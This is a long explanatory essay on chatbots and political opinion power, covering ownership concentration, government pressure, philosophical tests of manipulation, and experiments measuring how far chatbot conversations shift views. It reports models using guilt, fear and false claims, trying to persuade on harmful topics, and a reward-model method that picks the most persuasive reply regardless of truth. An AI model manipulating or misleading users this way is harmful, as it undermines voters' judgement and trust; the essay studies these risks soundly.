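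A chatbot differs from older media most in how few people it takes to change its answers for everyone. A newspaper owner who wants a new line on immigration has to get editors and reporters to write it, while a chatbot's owner only has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, as xAI did with Grok. Allen and Weyl observe that even strongmen have to work through layers of bureaucracy, whereas the technicians who design a leading model affect its users far more directly. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees when they wrote. It now has thousands, some of whom could object to an order or leak it, but the final decision can still rest with very few people.

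Outsiders might not notice a change that slanted a chatbot's answers. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so a rival can point to it and object. Chatbot answers are private. They vary with the wording of the question, and the same question can produce different answers on different days, so one odd reply proves little. Researchers can put thousands of test questions to a chatbot before and after an update, but they have to guess which subjects to ask about, and they may miss a slant that appears only when the chatbot has information about the user.

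### Was the old media any less concentrated?

A sceptic can point out that citizens have long lived with concentrated media. According to Gounalakis (2025), in *Social Media, KI & Co*, three groups had 88% of German television viewing in 2024: public broadcasters (52.3%), the RTL group (21.5%) and ProSiebenSat.1 (14.2%). Many Germans who now ask a chatbot about politics once relied on one evening news programme. For them, having several chatbots and the rest of the internet to choose from may be an improvement.

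Gounalakis, who chairs the KEK, still regards AI as a "concentration accelerator", because the big platforms own the data that AI systems need. The KEK also considers the variety of the internet partly an illusion. Schmitz-Berndt (2025) explains in *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion* that the commission found a few large providers often dominate what looks like a wide choice and can influence the content. The KEK is asking for more powers, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But the comparison with television isn't entirely reassuring, because Germany allowed concentrated broadcasting under close supervision, and the programmes were public, so a biased one could cause a row.

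### How far one company could shift opinion

A simple calculation shows what the fear depends on. All the inputs are invented. Suppose that 40% of voters consult chatbots about politics, that one provider serves 60% of these people, and that it slants its answers enough to move its users by an average of 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale of support for a candidate. The average shift across the electorate is

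0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.48 points.

Suppose a rival serves the other 40% of chatbot users and leans just as strongly the other way. It shifts the electorate by 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.32 points in the opposite direction, which cancels two thirds of the first company's effect and leaves a net shift of 0.16 points. If both companies leaned the same way, the shift would be 0.8 points, the same as if one company served every chatbot user.

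| Case | Net shift in points |
|---|---|
| Starting case, with a neutral rival | 0.48 |
| All voters consult chatbots | 1.20 |
| The provider serves all chatbot users | 0.80 |
| The slant moves users by 10 points instead of 2 | 2.40 |
| The rival leans equally the other way | 0.16 |
| The rival leans the other way, and the provider's share is 70% | 0.32 |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result when the rival is neutral. But the proportion of voters who consult chatbots can grow at most two and a half times from 40%, and the provider's share can't double from 60%. The effect on each user has much more room to grow, so it matters most in this case. It is also the hardest input to know in advance, and only experiments can show whether 2 points is realistic.

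When the rival leans the other way, market share matters more because the net shift then depends on the gap between the two companies' shares. Raising the provider's share from 60% to 70% widens this gap from 20 to 40 percentage points and doubles the net shift, even though the provider has only a sixth more users.

Users who leave can also have a large effect. If a quarter of the provider's customers notice the slant and switch to a neutral rival, the provider's share falls to 45% and the shift shrinks from 0.48 to 0.36 points. If they switch to a rival that leans the other way, the net shift is 0.08 points in the rival's direction, so an owner who slants a chatbot clumsily may help the other side.

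But customers can leave only if they notice the slant and have a better alternative. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* describes how today's big online platforms championed openness while they were growing, then closed their systems once they dominated, which made it harder for users to switch. Someone whose chatbot has stored years of her work and preferences might put up with a few political answers she dislikes, particularly if she mostly uses it to write emails.

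The example describes shifts in opinion, not votes. If 2% of the provider's users switched from one candidate to the other, the rival provider stayed neutral and everyone voted, 0.48% of the electorate would switch. That would change the gap between the candidates by 0.96 percentage points, which could reverse only a very close result. If the example used Pew's 13% instead of the invented 40%, the gap would change by only about 0.3 points.

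The example may also understate the danger. It covers one slant on one candidate, but an owner could favour the same causes for years. Users also pass on what they learn to friends who don't use chatbots. However, the effect of each conversation may fade.

### Control by governments

A government can gain opinion power through chatbots by owning the provider, censoring what chatbots may say, or pressuring private companies, without having to build a better chatbot. Suppose it lets three AI companies know that any company whose chatbot discusses a corruption case will lose its public contracts. If all three comply, citizens may take the silence of three apparently independent chatbots as a sign that there is nothing to discuss.

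Competition offers little protection, because the same government can threaten every company in the country. Concentration makes this easier, since three companies take less effort to pressure than three hundred. Allen and Weyl warn that current AI development creates choke points that an authoritarian government could take over. They add that such governments have less to fear from AI than democracies do, because concentrated power would not change their character and they only have to avoid chaos.

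In the interview with Gultasli, Allen also worries about companies becoming more powerful than states. She compares them to the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow and then struggled to control. She thinks states can win a similar struggle today, and she recommends breaking up large companies, as the United States did in the early twentieth century. The method matters because splitting an AI company into five disperses its opinion power, whereas putting it under a minister's control only transfers that power to the government.

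### What rulers might do with cheap persuasion

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) built a mathematical model in which a government with great power over opinion often prefers a divided public to one where everybody agrees with it.

In this model, a ruling elite needs majority support to carry out a policy. It can change how many citizens support the policy, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite also knows that changing circumstances may later lead it to want the opposite policy.

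Suppose the government wants a pipeline that 70% of citizens support, but might want to cancel it next year. Cancelling it would require an even split in the model, so the government would have to move opinion by 20 percentage points. If support were 55%, it would have to move opinion by only 5 points. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the distance, the smaller move costs a sixteenth as much. A government that might change its mind therefore benefits from a divided public. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and that it takes larger steps when persuasion becomes cheaper. He calls this a "polarization pull", using polarisation to mean only that opinion is evenly divided, not that the two sides hate each other.

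The result changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is now dangerous for the government, because its rival can win a majority cheaply as well. The government may do better to push opinion so far to one side that its rival cannot afford to reverse it. Let *H* be what an elite gains from getting its policy, and let *kx*² be the cost of moving opinion by a distance *x*. In the last round of the game, the rival will pay for a move of less than

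Δ = √(*H*/*k*).

If Δ is 20 points, 70% support is enough to deter the rival. If AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, *k* falls to a quarter of its value and Δ doubles to 40 points, so the government would need 90% support to deter the rival. Competition between elites can therefore produce more agreement among citizens. But in Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, very cheap persuasion leads back to an even split, because no majority is large enough to be safe from the rival.

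If the model is right, control of public opinion may be concentrated even in a country with close elections and lively disagreement. Wide agreement does not prove that citizens are free of such control, since a government may have manufactured that agreement to shut out the opposition.

Kunievsky's paper is purely theoretical and does not show that any government behaves this way. It assumes that elites can move opinion if they pay enough, and that whoever governs has far more influence than the opposition. Persuasion could also be very expensive, as Kalla and Broockman's near-zero estimate of persuasive effects in US general elections suggests. In that case, the model predicts that rulers will mostly leave public opinion as it is.

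## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Most political messages fall somewhere between honest argument and outright fabrication, and philosophers disagree about where in that range manipulation begins. This matters for AI because whether a chatbot's answer counts as manipulation can depend on which definition is used.

Any test for manipulation has to account for varied examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, such as guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgement. All of them fall between reasoning with a person and forcing her, but so does wearing a suit to a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulative.

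### Four tests

In 2019 Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Suppose a party learns from browsing data that a woman worries about crime late in the evening, and pays to show her its advertisements then. She sees the advertisement but does not know why it appeared at that hour. The definition fits this case well, but it fits guilt trips and nagging poorly because they are hard to miss. A canvasser who tells a man that his late mother would be ashamed of him for not voting hides nothing, yet this looks like manipulation.

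Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, even if the tactic is not. But the canvasser's intention is obvious too. Many hidden influences, such as a clear typeface that makes an article easier to follow, also bother nobody. And if manipulation had to be hidden, telling people about it would end it, which seems too easy.

Other writers, among them the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, have tied manipulation to influence that bypasses or subverts people's reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people want a drink without their noticing it. Such advertising probably doesn't work nearly as well as its reputation suggests, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulative. Taken literally, though, "bypassing" would exclude guilt trips, because their victims still think about what to do. If the word instead covers every influence other than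 argument, then graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking would count as manipulative, and perhaps so would asking a voter to imagine how she would feel as a refugee.

Manipulation may damage reasoning without bypassing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators turn people's ability to reason against them. A voter who hears a forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe may reason well when she concludes that she should vote for someone else. The recording would have no effect if she didn't reason from it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are many kinds of reasons, and it is unclear which ones a manipulator must interfere with. They might be the reasons that follow from the voter's own goals, or those that morality gives her.

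*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) proposed a broader test, which defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is fixed on something that matters less to the choice than other things do. By this test, Iago manipulates Othello in Shakespeare's play because he gives him a false belief and a jealousy that the facts do not justify. The test also covers a campaign that makes voters terrified of a crime that almost never happens.

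Pressure is harder to explain on this account. A student may go to a party rally because her friends will sulk if she doesn't, without having any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases. He now treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. Critics are not sure that pressure always works this way, since the student might reasonably decide that keeping her friends is worth going to the rally.

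Philosophers who accept this kind of test also disagree about whose standard decides that a belief or feeling is faulty. Suppose a campaigner sincerely believes that a new phone mast will give children cancer, and frightens parents into opposing it. He is manipulating them if their fear is judged by the facts, but not if it is judged by his own beliefs. Applying the factual standard in politics requires somebody to decide which fears are justified, and parties disagree about that.

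On Michael Klenk's account, manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it shows people a reason to do what the manipulators want. They need not want anyone to make a mistake. Suppose a campaign tests 500 versions of an advertisement and runs whichever brings in the most donations. If that version is misleading, the campaign has manipulated its donors, even though nobody planned to mislead them. But if the clearest and most accurate version wins, the campaign has picked it with the same indifference, and it seems odd to say that it manipulated people by giving them good reasons. Klenk could answer that the campaign still behaved manipulatively, and that its donors were lucky to see an accurate advertisement.

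These problems have led some philosophers to stop looking for an exact definition. Shlomo Cohen thinks cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that people object to and asking whether it really is objectionable. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for the legal right against some forms of manipulation that he proposed in 2025. Barnhill's advice is useful in political arguments, where both sides can often agree that an advertisement hides its sponsor or exaggerates a danger, even if they would never agree to call it manipulation.

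### When nobody intends to manipulate

Suppose a political party uses software to increase the number of people who pledge to vote for the party. The software tries thousands of combinations of words, pictures and sending times, and keeps the ones that work. It may settle on messages that exploit lonely people's wish for approval. Choosing these messages would be manipulation if a person did it, but nobody at the party asked for them, and most people doubt that software has intentions.

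*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) describes a simpler case, in which a campaign uses an LLM to write and send individual text messages. Some of the messages contain false or misleading claims, which mislead the recipients even though no one on the staff knows about them.

It is hard to call either case manipulation on Noggle's original account, which requires an attempt. The hidden-influence test fits more easily, since a person can be unaware of an influence that nobody designed. Klenk's test also fits fairly well, because software that selects messages only by the number of pledges is designed without regard to whether the messages give people reasons.

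The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to address whether software can manipulate people if it has no intentions. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and accept that the software manipulates nobody, but then a party could avoid the charge by leaving its choice of tactics to a machine. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". Others would hold designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent such influence.

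Carelessness seems the best basis for blame, because people already blame each other for it. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator may simply want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get them to do it. A party that sends a million messages without anyone reading them first is reckless in much the same way. In the cases that cause most political concern, a person has also set the goal. For example, xAI's staff meant to change Grok's answers when they edited its instructions, whatever result they expected.

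### Judging statements by where they lead

Tarsney avoids the question of intention by defining deception and manipulation through their effects. He compares what a person believes or chooses after an AI system's statement with what she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, in which she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices.

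For a yes-or-no question, this can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability a voter currently gives to some claim, *q* the probability she would give it under semi-ideal conditions, and *r* the probability she gives it after hearing the statement. The statement is deceptive if it typically makes

|*r* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a budget plan will close her local hospital, but would say 60% if she had full information and time. Her estimate is 20 points too low. A leaflet that lowers it to 30% is deceptive because it leaves her 30 points off. A leaflet that raises it to 90% also leaves her 30 points off, so it is deceptive too, even though it pushed her in the right direction. A leaflet that raises it to 75% exaggerates the risk, but it is not deceptive under this definition because she ends up only 15 points off.

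The definition covers misleading statements that are true. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that would raise them for everyone. The definition also covers misleading people for their own good. A chatbot could still be deceptive if it hid evidence about a vaccine's side effects to lead users to the justified conclusion that the vaccine is safe. Tarsney wants to rule this out because someone, probably the chatbot's developer or a regulator, would otherwise have to decide which conclusions are justified.

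For the same reason, semi-ideal conditions do not require people to reason well. Someone may be so attached to a conspiracy theory that she would still believe it after seeing all the evidence and thinking for a month. If a chatbot shows her one accurate document that shakes her belief, it moves her away from what she would endorse, so by this definition it has, oddly, deceived her. Thormann (2026) also argues that behaviour-based definitions of AI deception, including Tarsney's, have crucial shortcomings.

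Researchers could test an AI system by measuring people's beliefs before and after they hear from it, then giving some of them the available evidence and time to study it. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours for a single model, which is too much when developers keep producing new variants. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. He would also require AI-written messages to disclose the model, the instructions it received and its unedited output. An AI checker that everybody relied on would itself have a good deal of opinion power. He thinks the law should require such a checker only if its training is politically neutral, for example through feedback from a random sample of the population.

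### Judging statements by how they work

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by its method in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They treat both as AI output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits *cognitive biases* and *heuristics* (predictable errors of judgement and the mental shortcuts behind them) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's ability to decide well for themselves.

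The definition refers to what is likely to happen, so it can apply to a machine without intentions. It does not treat every appeal to emotion as manipulation, because feelings can be relevant to a decision.

The two approaches differ on the case of a voter who wants to vote but is tempted to stay at home. A chatbot tells her that her family would be ashamed of her, and she goes to the polling station. For Tarsney, this is not manipulation if she would endorse the choice on informed reflection. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably say it is, because the chatbot used guilt to influence her. They distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done by interfering with someone's thinking, from *outcome harm*, such as a bad decision. Manipulation involves process harm even when the outcome is good. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, for example if someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious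 meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about her body in the same conversation. Mental shortcuts are also a normal part of politics. Many voters choose by party label, and reminding them of a candidate's party hardly seems manipulative. Much therefore depends on whether a message makes a decision worse, which is a matter of judgement.

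### How AI laboratories define and test for it

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for dealing with severe risks from its most advanced models. The company now tracks whether a model is dangerously good at manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the framework's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes settings. The definition requires a large effect but does not explain what makes influence manipulative. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

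Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats "persuasion and manipulation" as one of seven areas of critical risk. Grouping persuasion with manipulation makes sense for a laboratory that fears any AI with great influence over people, but it leaves open whether the influence is wrong.

The most detailed published test comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave their opinion on a 0 to 100 scale, then either talked with the model for at least five exchanges or read information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

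The model had a covert goal in every conversation. In some, the researchers told it to pursue the goal with particular manipulative tactics. In others they did not mention these tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. They then used another LLM to look for eight tactics in the conversations about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- attacks on outsiders or opponents
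- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these manipulative techniques. Without that instruction, 8.8% did. A campaign could therefore end up sending manipulative messages even if it only told a chatbot which side to argue for.

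More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot were better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacking outsiders and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

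The chatbot had its largest advantage over the cards on investments and its smallest on health. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems harmless in one country may be harmful in another.

The experiment could not show how much of the effect was due to manipulation, because it had no third chatbot that openly argued for one side using only honest reasons. Akbulut and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", since people may have changed their minds because of good arguments.

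The list of tactics also leaves out false statements of fact and the omission of important evidence, so a chatbot could mislead a voter with carefully selected statistics and still score zero. This is a serious weakness in a test of political manipulation, particularly because other experiments have found that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate.

The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful or extreme ideas. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. In a follow-up with newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did this on plainly harmful topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was worse than its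 predecessor. Google DeepMind's test examines how a model argues rather than what it argues for. A model that refuses to defend terrorism could still use guilt to promote a harmless cause.

### Four political messages

The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same messages. Suppose a city is about to vote on a cap on rents, and a voter encounters one of the following:

- A chatbot that she takes to be neutral gives her six true facts against the cap and none in favour.
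- A chatbot makes 25 factual claims against the cap in quick succession, and four of them are false.
- A comedy programme posts a deepfake of the mayor singing a love song to a landlord, with a large label saying that it is fake.
- A campaign learns that her rent has just gone up and that she is afraid of losing her home. That night it sends her accurate figures on evictions.

| Is it manipulation? | True but one-sided facts | False claims in a dense argument | Labelled satirical deepfake | True message timed to a fear |
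|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she can't easily tell what is missing | Yes | No | Yes, if she can't easily tell why it came then |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Only if selection distorts her reasoning | Yes, if feeding reason false facts subverts it | No, unless all ridicule counts | Yes, if fear stops her thinking clearly |
| Faulty beliefs or emotions (Noggle) | Yes, if meant to give a false impression | Yes, if meant to mislead | No, if the mockery is fair | Yes, if meant to make her fear excessive |
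| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if chosen only for effect | Yes, if nobody cared what was true | Only if chosen purely for effect | Yes, if timed only for effect |
| Tarsney | Yes, if it leads her away from her informed view | Yes, if it leads her away from her informed view | Usually not | Yes, if she would choose differently on informed reflection |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Unclear, since the facts are true but the picture is not | Yes | Usually not | Probably, if it exploits her fear to weaken her judgement |

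The tests give the most similar results for the false claims, but their results differ if the falsehoods are accidental. LLMs sometimes invent facts without anyone intending it. If the chatbot's owner had taken great care to prevent this, Noggle and Klenk would have little reason to call it manipulation. Tarsney could still call the answer deceptive, because the voter ends up just as badly misinformed.

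One-sided facts are harder to judge because the judgment depends heavily on what the voter expects. If the chatbot introduced itself as the landlords' advocate, she would know to look for the other side, and the influence would no longer be hidden. Disclosure might not satisfy Tarsney, since the voter may still be misled if she never looks for the other side.

Like the message about evictions, a flood warning sent to people who live by a river is true and appeals to a known fear. Most people would welcome the warning. It is sent because the river is rising, which gives residents a reason to act, whereas the campaign chose its moment because the voter was upset. Her fear may still be reasonable, and the figures may help her vote in her own interest. Anyone who calls the message manipulative is therefore objecting to how the campaign used her distress, even if the message did her no harm.

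The satirical video passes most of the tests because nobody is likely to mistake it for real footage. The deepfake of James Talarico is less clear, because a viewer who missed its faint label could be misled about what he said. The advertisement is manipulative on most of these accounts if its makers intended that result or did not care whether it happened.

### Does ordinary politics fail as well?

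One objection is that human politicians already do all this. A candidate's speech presents the facts that help her and leaves out the rest. Her advisers test slogans on focus groups and keep the ones that work, and her party talks about crime when voters are worried about it. Noggle observed in 1996 that even people who would never steal or assault anyone often manipulate others. If normal campaigning counts as manipulation under these tests, they may be too strict to apply to AI.

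One answer is that normal campaigning may be manipulative and people have become used to it. But if that charge applies to every party, it is no reason to single out AI.

Tarsney argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. Voters know to discount a politician's claim that she is confident of winning. People also have roughly similar abilities, which limits how far one person can take advantage of another without lying outright. An AI system might very effectively mislead millions of people at once while staying within the normal rules of honesty. Rival parties' AI systems might not cancel each other out, because one party could get a better system a few months before the other and use it to win an election.

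El-Sayed and colleagues write that a chatbot can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice, in conversations that no one else reviews. A stricter rule may also be easier to justify for machines than for people. Tarsney cites an argument by Evans and colleagues that AI systems can probably meet higher standards than humans, that they are cheaper to monitor, and that protecting their freedom to lie matters less.

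This reply is strongest for chatbots that people use as advisers. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rent cap usually expects a fair summary, may not know enough to notice what is missing, and cannot see the instructions the chatbot was given. The claim about unequal knowledge does not depend on the chatbot being unusually persuasive.

The reply is weaker for campaign material written with AI. Drafting a party leaflet with an LLM does not make it more misleading, and readers can discount it like any other leaflet. Writing more messages does not guarantee more readers, either. It would make more sense to apply the stricter standard to particular uses, such as private conversations and advice presented as neutral, than to every text that AI helped to write.

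### What evidence could settle

Experiments could answer several of the factual questions in the table. Researchers could ask voters whether they noticed that a chatbot's facts were one-sided, or whether they knew why they received a message when they did. They could test whether a frightening message still works after people have had a day to think. Tarsney's comparison would show whether people keep their new opinion after seeing the other side's evidence. Comparing an openly partisan chatbot with one presented as neutral would show how far people correct for a bias they know about, which matters to the argument for a stricter standard.

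Evidence cannot show whether it is wrong to frighten someone into a choice she would have made anyway. Tarsney could agree with El-Sayed and colleagues on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether it was manipulation. The EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques applies only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Someone who thinks interfering with a person's judgement is wrong in itself will find the ban too narrow.

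Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation can be justified, though few think it is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many would say that the manipulation is still bad but that saving lives outweighs this, so the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work. Others think manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all, and Cohen argues that it is not even typically bad, because small manipulations help people get along.

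Political campaigners can easily abuse this kind of justification, since many of them believe the country will suffer if they lose. The interrogator is dealing with an immediate danger and one person who is hiding the truth about it. A manipulative campaign, by contrast, overrides the judgement of the voters who are supposed to decide whether its fears are justified.

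## How far conversations with AI change political opinions and actions

The influence a campaign or a chatbot's owner could gain over an electorate depends heavily on how far one conversation moves one person. Since late 2024, researchers have measured this in randomised experiments with more than 100,000 participants. Right after talking with a chatbot that argues for one side of a policy question, people are typically about 10 points closer to that side on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of this shift fades within months. The main experiments paid people to take part, so they do not show what happens when voters are free to ignore the chatbot.

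### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues, from immigration to public sector pay. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations had to last at least two exchanges and could last up to ten. The average was seven exchanges, which took nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

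Conversations with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its larger GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with the control group. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an LLM. Conversation moved opinion further than the written message did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved readers by about 7 points, so a campaign could get most of the effect from a short text if people read it.

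*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) had also found that static AI messages can shift opinion. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly improved on a generic AI message. Sample size may explain the disagreement about interaction, because a smaller experiment can easily miss a 3-point difference.

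Larger models persuaded better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training adds 1.6 points. However, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, even though both are probably the same size. The likely reason is *post-training*, the training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 single messages written by 24 models and found that extra size helped less and less.

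If persuasiveness depended mainly on model size, only the few companies that can afford the largest models would have the most persuasive ones. Post-training is much cheaper, so more actors can use it, although a company that discovers a very effective method could keep it secret.

### How a reward model picks a reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make chatbots more persuasive. Their most successful method used a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's possible replies. They trained it to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person would be persuaded by the end. For training, they used 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured how far each participant's opinion moved.

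Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he opposes a congestion charge because he drives his mother to hospital. The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies. One might cite figures on air pollution, another might describe exemptions for patients, and a third might question how often he makes the trip. The reward model predicts the effect of each draft, and the man sees only the one with the highest score. The process repeats each time he answers. The score does not measure whether a reply is true or fair, so this way of choosing replies is close to the indifference to reasons that Klenk regards as manipulative.

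The reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open-weight models from Meta. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, can run on a laptop. Its effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. Training chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

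A party or a foreign agency could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading model or the safeguards that a commercial provider might impose. It would still need thousands of conversations in which the change in a person's opinion was measured, and these are expensive to collect. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported this research, does not let the researchers share most transcripts from their later experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

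### Personal data adds little

Personalisation had a small effect. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In other versions, they also used age, gender, party and other personal details to train the chatbot or its reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

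This supports the sceptics' view that microtargeting achieves less than people fear. But even without a file on the man in the example, a chatbot could respond to what he said about his mother. The experiments therefore show that having information about a person in advance adds little to a conversation's effect, but they do not show that responding to individuals is useless. Data on voters can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

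### Many claims, some of them false

The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points. Those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points. Two approaches from research on human persuasion did worse than this simple instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

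Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. But pushing a chatbot to make more claims often made it less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professional human checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to focus on information and 78% when it was not. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be false or mostly false, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

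The falsehoods are probably a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. In later experiments by the same group, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. A campaign could therefore insist on accuracy without losing much persuasive power, but voters would give it little reason to. David Rand, a senior author of the study, warned in a release carried by AIhub that even arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

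A replication suggests that instructing chatbots to use facts does not always make them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, copied the information prompt in experiments with 19,145 Americans and found no overall benefit. The prompt made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5. Conversations that relied on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that suggested concrete action, such as calling a representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion. The study covered only two issues, and the chatbots chose their own tactics in the conversations compared, so this is weak evidence about why persuasion works. The study provides better evidence that prompting advice based on one model may not work for another.

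### Presidential candidates

Most voters have firmer views on presidential candidates than on policies such as a congestion charge. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots can change preferences between candidates. They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates.

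In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, note that this is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which would be about 1.3 points if the same share remained among these voters.

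The effect is less than half as large as the typical effect on policy opinions. This fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why late campaigning fails, which is that voters already know most of what they care to know about the candidates. An experiment on an unfamiliar policy may therefore be a poor guide to effects on a presidential vote.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so disclosing a chatbot's purpose evidently does not stop it from working. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments about policy worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. The chatbots were instructed to be truthful, but in all three countries those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

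### AI against advertisements and human experts

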